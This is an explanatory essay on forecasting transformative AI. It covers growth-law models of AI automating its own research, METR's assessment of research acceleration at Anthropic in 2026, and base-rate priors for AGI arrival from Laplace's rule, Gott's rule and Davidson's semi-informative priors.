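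While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy computers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster than the larger AI workforce can offset, and progress slows.

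In this table β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Next ten doublings | 1.4 years | 10 years | 81 years |

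At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years. Real software would reach some limit first. But early measurements would barely distinguish the three cases, in which software takes 22, 24 or 26 months to become four times as good.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that λ is at most 1, because adding people who work in parallel increases output less than proportionally. The accelerating case is still possible under this assumption, because the doubling times depend only on λ − β. For example, λ = 1 with β = 0.8 gives the same column as λ = 1.2 with β = 1.

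Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past data. If software has improved at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down. But the estimates of software progress they list range widely, from a 2.5-fold improvement in frontier software each year to a tenfold one. If effort tripled each year, those figures would put the ratio at 0.83 or 2.1. With β = 1, a ratio of 0.83 means that the loop slows down, while 2.1 means that a series of doublings, the first taking 12 months, ends in less than two years.

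Effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that growth added much to total effort, the same software progress would imply a lower ratio.

### Would computing run short?

AI research takes experiments as well as thinking, and a company can multiply the AI systems that do its research much faster than its chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing. If it is well above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing by designing better experiments, but if it is well below 1, they will produce ideas faster than the available computers can test them.

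The next table shows how total research effort changes when labour increases and computing stays fixed, assuming the two count equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu find that with an elasticity above 1, the condition for an explosion in the loop is still that λ exceeds β. With an elasticity below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, so an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible.

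They then estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the estimate depends on how far the companies shifted from people to computing in response. When they measured computing in raw operations, they got 2.58, which means labour could easily replace it. But models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the best model became more expensive even though each operation became cheaper. When they allowed for this, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

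The two estimates fall at opposite ends of the table, and the data don't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. A constant error in that fraction would not affect the estimates, but if the fraction changed over the years, both could be wrong. The first estimate has better data behind it. But if raw operations were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the result, and it changed it completely.

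The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If AI became better than people at predicting from a small model how a large one would behave, the need for large experiments would limit research less. Nobody can tell from 2014 to 2024 data whether this will happen, because people did nearly all the research in those years.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects the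 true figure was somewhat lower.

Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on one, and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The code count may still be informative. Thomas Kwa calculated in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

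AI helps most where a computer can check the result. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The evidence on research judgment is more limited. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In another experiment, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a problem in AI safety, while two people had closed 23% in about a week. But humans had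 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But if AI helps with some steps more than others, it can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the computing. If AI made one step need almost no computing but could not improve the other, training would become only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall. Some steps also have a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

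The same economists estimated how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself today, while people still do part of the research. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so AI would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive over that range to reach the threshold. Even if it had made them four times as productive, the gain would be only about 9% a point. The economists conclude that the loop did not yet sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

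### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

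METR based the published part of the estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

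The public scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule that out.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

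The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders have to take that largely on trust. METR does not accept payment for its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

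Anthropic had publicly reported a smaller speedup. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's risk report. The difference matters because a doubling is part of the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models had plausibly crossed that threshold already, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

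The speedup surprised some people who follow AI research closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a figure of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) argued that an overall doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

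The argument divides AI progress into two sources, better software and more computing for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of about two to three times.

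Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. On these assumptions, progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 in the growth law and research effort triples every year. If AI doubled that effort once and then stopped improving, the pace of software progress would double at first, then fall to 1.4 times its old level after six months and 1.2 times after a year. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to keep the pace doubled. Cotra concludes that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

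The extrapolation then assumes that this continues, with better AI speeding up the researchers, who build better AI sooner. On that assumption, superintelligence arrives within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, says it applies if the acceleration compounds, and describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain.

Under the growth law, the pace of progress depends heavily on that condition. Suppose software quality used to triple every year but now improves 2.5 to 3 times as fast, doubling about every two and a half to three months, and that AI does all the research from here, with β = 1. A thousandfold improvement would then take about 15 to 18 months if λ = 1.2 and four to five years if λ = 0.8, compared with a little over six years at the old pace.

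Even a feedback loop that slows down over time therefore outpaces the old trend if it starts fast enough. A large initial speedup could bring great changes within a few years whether or not λ > β, the condition forecasters often use to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one.

Cotra's calculation also bears on the computing bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort, so AI labour alone could not have made software improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. If METR's central estimate is right, either the bottleneck is weaker than those assumptions imply or Anthropic also greatly increased the computing it used for experiments. At the low end of METR's range, with a total speedup of 1.3, software would have to improve only 1.6 times as fast, so a tight bottleneck would still be possible.

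### What a twofold speedup can show

If METR is even roughly right about AI's share of the acceleration, the feedback loop exists. But a forecaster can't infer from this whether λ is greater than β, because AI that does part of the research would speed it up in either case. A twofold speedup is about as likely if the loop will later fizzle as if it will explode, so observing one provides almost no evidence about which will happen.

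Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes a similar point using a number like an epidemic's reproduction number. It compares how much each improvement in AI boosts further research with how much harder further research has become. When the number is above 1, gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. If AI supplied all the effort in the growth law, the number would be λ/β. Money and staff can produce rapid progress even while the number is below 1. When it is just above 1, self-improvement can at first look like ordinary progress.

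In Burtsev's model, it takes time to turn each improvement into a working successor, and this limits how quickly gains can grow, however fast the research goes. With a six-month development cycle and a reproduction number of 2, gains can double at most every six months. With a reproduction number of 1.2, doubling takes at least 23 months. A takeoff lasting days would therefore require a very short cycle, for example because the AI could improve itself without a new training run lasting months.

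Companies also learn from one another. If each improvement at either of two companies led to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other, neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. An evaluator who studied only one of them could wrongly conclude that the reproduction number was safely below 1.

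A crude update of the 15% test still suggests that Anthropic had not reached a self-sustaining loop by November. Staff estimates rose from four times in March to about twelve times, a threefold gain in labour. If labour is half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, effort rose about 1.7-fold. That would meet the threshold only if Anthropic's best model had gained fewer than four index points in those eight months, a slower pace than its average since early 2025. But both staff figures are informal, and the 15% threshold could also be quite wrong.

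The speedup fits Christiano's expectation that mediocre self-improvement would come before the explosive kind, though Yudkowsky can still cite the economy's ordinary growth in support of his view.

### Takeoff models

A takeoff model uses assumptions about returns and bottlenecks to calculate dates and durations. Davidson's model, which gave a takeoff of a few years, starts from computing power and tracks AI's spread through the whole economy. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on the automation of AI research, so its approach can produce a fast takeoff inside a laboratory before most workers notice much change.

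Kwa simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters. According to METR, in February 2026 the simplified version predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The writer Benjamin Todd instead extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes his projection that Claude will be leading the research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

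Models like these can be proved wrong before the transition, which is a point in their favour. According to Mowshowitz, METR's twofold speedup is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, so that scenario was, if anything, a little slow. But a model with the wrong ratio of λ to β can still predict the speedup of 2026 correctly, because that ratio has little influence until AI does most of the research. In the older forecast described earlier, whether takeoff was gradual or sudden depended on the assumed schedule for handing research over to AI. Forecasters now have the first few data points for that schedule, all from one company.

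### Measurements that would narrow the answer

In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the most uncertain part of the loop is how much a more capable model raises the rate of software progress. They know of several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies could supply much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast software has improved, and how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI models. With both, outsiders could recalculate λ/β instead of assuming that software and effort each triple every year.

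The best test of the computing bottleneck would be an experiment in which a company gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If they expect doubling either one alone to help very little but doubling both to help a great deal, computing is likely to hold AI researchers back. The answers would be opinions, but they would directly address a question that the data from 2014 to 2024 did not settle.

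Repeated measurements would be more informative than a single one. If a company held staff and computing constant in its calculations and each new model raised research productivity by a larger percentage than the last, the loop would be getting stronger. But λ and β could change as AI took over the parts of research that people still do. Companies cannot yet measure what happens when AI chooses all the experiments, only how well it speeds up those that people have chosen.

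Researchers can use public records to look for a speedup without a company's permission. In an August 2026 study for METR, Cunningham and Nate Rush examined counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. The algorithms matter most for the feedback loop. More mathematical proofs would show that AI had become better at research, but only discoveries that make AI cheaper or more capable would help build the next model.

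## What probability should a date get when nothing has happened yet?

Researchers have been trying to build general AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and after 70 years they have not succeeded. This record is useful even to someone who distrusts every measurement of AI progress, because simple rules can turn it into probabilities. Forecasters use the result as a prior, the probability they start from before considering other evidence.

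### Laplace's rule

The best-known rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and starts by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more failures after the first n:

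(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 70 years of failure, the chance of no success in the next 10 years is 71/81, so the chance of success is about 12%. Over the next 100 years, the chance of no success is 71/171, so the chance of success is about 58%. The median wait is 71 years.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. The philosopher John Norton recounts that Laplace took history to go back 5,000 years and put the odds of the sun rising the next day at about 1.8 million to 1. The AI forecast uses the same calculation, with another year of failure in place of another sunrise.

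### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula by a different argument. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the middle half of that life. At the start of that half, the time remaining is three times the time elapsed, and at the end it is a third. So there is a 50% chance that the thing's remaining life is between one third and three times its present age. More generally, the chance that its remaining life is at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y).

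Gott thought of this while looking at the Berlin Wall and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, according to the account the physicist Carlton Caves quotes in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000).

Here is what the rule gives for AI, with 70 years elapsed.

| Interval | Remaining wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23 to 210 years |
| 80% | 8 to 630 years |
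| 95% | 2 to 2,700 years |

Gott has applied the rule to Broadway plays, the magazine *Nature* and the human species. In 1996 he applied it to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917, and gave a 95% chance that their next win would come between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves (2008) calculates in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's rule gave them only a 10% chance of winning by then. Giving the team a one-in-30 chance each year, because there were about 30 clubs, would have made it 26%.

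Caves's main objection is that the argument stops working once you know the thing's age. Suppose a lecture always lasts exactly an hour. Someone who walks in at a random moment has a 50% chance of arriving in the first half. But if the lecture began 50 minutes ago, it will end in ten minutes, while Gott's rule still gives it a 50% chance of lasting at least another 50. The forecast should depend on how long such things usually last. If S(t) is the chance that something of this kind lasts longer than t years, the chance that it lasts more than another m years after reaching age t is S(t + m)/S(t). This matches Gott's rule only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that the thing has no typical duration. Caves concludes that people should use the rule only when they can't identify any time scale.

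A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objects that observers are not spread evenly over time. Far more people are interested in the date of AI now than in 1960. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks when it will arrive will ask during the last doubling, so a typical asker should expect AI soon. Caves's objection applies here too, because a forecaster who already knows that it is 2026 learns nothing more from imagining being a random observer.

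### Why the mean wait is infinite

Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the wait exceeds m years is 71/(71 + m), which falls so slowly that the mean wait is infinite. If we count every wait longer than 1,000 years as exactly 1,000, the mean is about 190 years. With a limit of a million years it is about 680, and with a limit of a billion it is about 1,170. The mean keeps rising because a higher limit counts more of the length of very long waits, which are unlikely but still add to the mean. The median stays at 71 years under all three limits.

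Gott's rule also gives an infinite mean wait, though both rules still make AI's eventual arrival certain. The infinite mean is a reason to report the median and an interval instead, since the mean depends almost entirely on how a forecaster treats waits of many thousands of years.

### How long is one trial?

In AI research, the choice of a year as the length of a trial is arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a decade without an earthquake a chance of one in two, and the second gave it one in eleven.

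Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on how long a trial lasts. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T), which is Gott's rule. After 70 years of failure in AI, the chance of success within the next ten is 11% if a trial lasts a decade, 12% if it lasts a year and 12.5% by their formula, so the choice of trial length hardly matters for forecasts from now on.

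But it mattered a great deal in 1956. With yearly trials, Laplace's rule would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. With monthly trials, the chance within ten years would have been 99%. Nobody should have believed this about such an ambitious project, and a prior that was far too optimistic at the start will still be too optimistic after some decades of failure. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same criticism of using the rule for any unprecedented event. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes the problem to the assumption that all values of p are equally likely. Under that assumption, a chance of success below 0.0001 is no more probable than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, though many real processes rarely succeed.

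The optimism can turn into extreme pessimism. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave a 20% chance that general AI was impossible and used Laplace's rule for the other 80%. Under the rule, 64 straight years of failure had only a one in 65 chance. By the end of 2020, the forecaster would have been 94% sure that general AI was impossible, merely because it hadn't arrived within a few years.

A long record of past events can make up for a bad prior. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile goes without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more until 2030. Using the last three such earthquakes, their rule gives 38% and a monthly version of Laplace's rule gives 24%. Using the last 14, their rule gives 44% and a yearly version of Laplace's rule gives 40%. General AI has no past arrivals to count, so the prior still matters.

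### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's basic method but lets the forecaster choose how likely the first trial was to succeed. The event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet, and asks what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

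If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/N, the probability on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, and a higher v makes the estimate fall more slowly with each failure. If someone starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures, the estimate falls to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson finds the fall to 1/600 much too large and the fall to 1/105 much too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

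Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Keeping v at 1 but lowering the first-trial probability to 1/300 has the same effect as adding 298 years of failure to the record under Laplace's rule. This reduces the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 from 20% to 16/379, or 4.2%.

To choose N, Davidson looks at four reference classes.

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so a cautious estimate is a 25% chance within 100 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic one is 1/50.
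- Other major technologies that people are trying to build now. If each had a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade, which seems unrealistic. This suggests a limit of about 1/100.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been only two in history, AGI's first-trial probability should be below about 1/130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about one chance in 170 of being solved in the next year. Davidson has the best data for this class but considers it the least relevant.

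Davidson settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. The estimate partly answers Caves, because it uses whatever people know about how long comparable projects take. But it brings back the dispute over reference classes described earlier, and the choice of N affects the answer more than any other choice.

### When did the attempt begin?

A forecaster also has to decide when to start counting failures. The count could start in 1956, when AI research began; in 1945, the date of the first digital computer; or around 1650, when philosophers were already trying to reduce reasoning to symbols. Someone could also argue that the serious attempt began around 2000, when, by one estimate, $1 billion could first buy about as much computing power as a human brain has. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020, with each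 calendar year counted as one trial.

| Start date | Laplace (1/2) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 17% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 4% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Under Laplace's rule, counting the years of failure from 2000 instead of 1956 more than doubles the estimated probability of AGI. With a starting probability of 1/300, the same change adds less than a percentage point, because someone who always expected AGI to be difficult learns little from a few decades of failure.

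The last row counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research, which is unreasonable. So Davidson also weights each year by how much technology advanced in it, using growth in French income per person as a rough measure. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 139 modern ones, and the chance at 1/300 rises from 0.22% to 3.1%.

### Counting research and computing

Counting calendar years has a similar problem even after 1956, because it gives 1960 the same weight as 2020. If the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 11% a year, it doubles about every seven years, so the last seven years contain as much research as all the years before them.

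One alternative is to count each year of work by one researcher as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. Davidson rejects this unit for two reasons. It concentrates most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, and it would leave the forecaster just as optimistic about the next year even after an ever-growing field had failed for 1,000 years.

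Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far as one trial. This fits a standard economic model in which discoveries get harder to find and each percentage gain in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. American research overall has grown by about 4.3% a year, so Davidson calibrates the method to give the same answer as calendar years for a field growing at that rate. AI research, growing at 11%, has about two and a half times as many trials each year as such a field. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 as about 40. If the first-trial probability for an ordinary year is 1/300, the chance of AGI in those 16 years is 40 in 498, or 8%, about twice the figure for calendar years.

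The third unit is a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI training run. Davidson treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing, because total researcher-years roughly doubled over seven years while better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings.

The forecast also depends on future spending. Davidson assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and considered two possible costs for the largest training run at that point. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if that run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. The $100 million assumption already looks far too low, because it is less than a thousandth of the yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026.

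Davidson also tried estimates based on biology, such as a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computing as a human brain does in 30 years. Some of these start counting only when training runs become large enough to compare with a brain, so they exclude most past failures. Together, the computing estimates average about 15%.

### From 1% to 18%

Davidson's final figure combines all three kinds of trial with some chance that AGI is impossible. Davidson sets the weights by judging how plausible each method was before 1956, then updates them because AGI had not arrived by 2020. This shifts weight away from methods that gave AGI a high probability of arriving by then.

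| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start around 2000 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
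| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

To get the 8%, Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving and what AI researchers expect. It was not his overall forecast in 2021, and it is not a current forecast. Adding only the fact that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025 reduces the central figure to 4.6%. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is clearly relevant to the date, but it would not change that number.

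### Objections to the trials

AGI probably requires many steps, each building on the last, so its chance of arriving in 1957 was far lower than in 1970. A model with a constant chance of success cannot represent this. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete multiple independent tasks, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25%. Requiring two tasks raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%, because probability shifts from the earliest years to later ones.

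But these models include no assumption about how many tasks are left. If researchers had failed at three independent tasks since 1956, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, the chance of completing all three by then would be 0.8%. To decide whether such tasks remain, forecasters have to judge the state of AI, which the prior was meant to avoid.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* goes further and says the method is useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort required. Forecasters could choose the distribution directly, and Davidson expects that any reasonable one based on the same assumptions would change the result by less than a factor of two. This supports the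 calculation, but forecasters still need a basis for the assumptions.

The method can also give the same forecast for very different events. Laplace's rule would have given the same date for a chess champion, AGI and superintelligence if researchers had begun working on all three in 1956. Davidson's version can separate them only if the forecaster chooses different inputs, such as a lower first-trial probability for superintelligence. Different inputs are also needed to avoid predicting absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson would give that a much earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and a higher chance of being impossible. These choices are sensible, but they mean that the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment. All these methods also treat arrival as a single event, which suits a sudden transition better than a gradual one.

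### What a weak prior can rule out

Defenders of these priors consider them rough, but argue that they still make extreme confidence hard to justify without other evidence. In Davidson's framework, past failure alone cannot bring the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, which weakens the argument, sometimes made, that AI researchers will almost certainly fail for decades more because they have failed for decades already. A lower figure has to come mainly from believing, before the research began, that AGI would be extraordinarily hard. With calendar years as trials, someone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.1% would have needed a median forecast in 1956 of nearly 16,000 years until AGI.

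The prior also limits confidence in an early date. To go from 8% to 90%, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100, or 6.7 bits. The required ratio is about 40 for a prior of 18% and about 900 for a prior of 1%.

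## Can any observation tell a transition 15 years away from one 200 years away?

Some people who worry about AI have argued that nobody will have strong evidence about the date until the transition is almost here. On this view, a world 15 years from the transition looks much like one 200 years from it. In both, companies release better models and researchers argue about what is still missing. Every observation would be about equally probable under the two hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and a forecaster who started at even odds would stay close to them.

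AI progress can be fast and easy to see without helping much to distinguish a near transition from a far one. Suppose AI was 90% likely to reach some famous milestone by now if the transition is near, and 80% likely if it is far. Reaching it would favor a near transition by a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Starting from even odds, a forecaster would need about 26 independent milestones like that to reach odds of 20 to 1.

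### A known speed and an unknown distance

Forecasters can measure how fast AI improves, but they don't know what level it has to reach for the transition to happen. At the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

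They have had to guess, and Kokotajlo has changed his guess. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he had assumed AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three years, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. With his estimated doubling time of four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months if the trend holds steady.

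Six months matters little when the alternatives are 15 and 200 years. On an exponential trend, even a large error in the threshold changes the forecast date only modestly. If the required horizon were a thousand times longer, AI would need ten more doublings, which would take about three and a half years at METR's recent pace of 129 days each. At that pace, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon would exceed the age of the universe in about 15 years.

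So a forecaster who expects the transition in 200 years has to assume that the trend will stop or that it measures something other than the ability that matters, because placing the threshold further along the same trend isn't enough.

### Five per cent in twenty years

In 2012, Hanson tried to estimate how far away human-level AI was by asking researchers how much progress they had made toward it. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and had just returned to a conference in his old field. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At a steady pace, 5% in 20 years implies 400 years in total, with 380 remaining. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

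Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects their answers. Some appear here with the wait each one implies.

| Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | Over 1,980 |
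| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 |

Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might define the field by the parts that had since succeeded.

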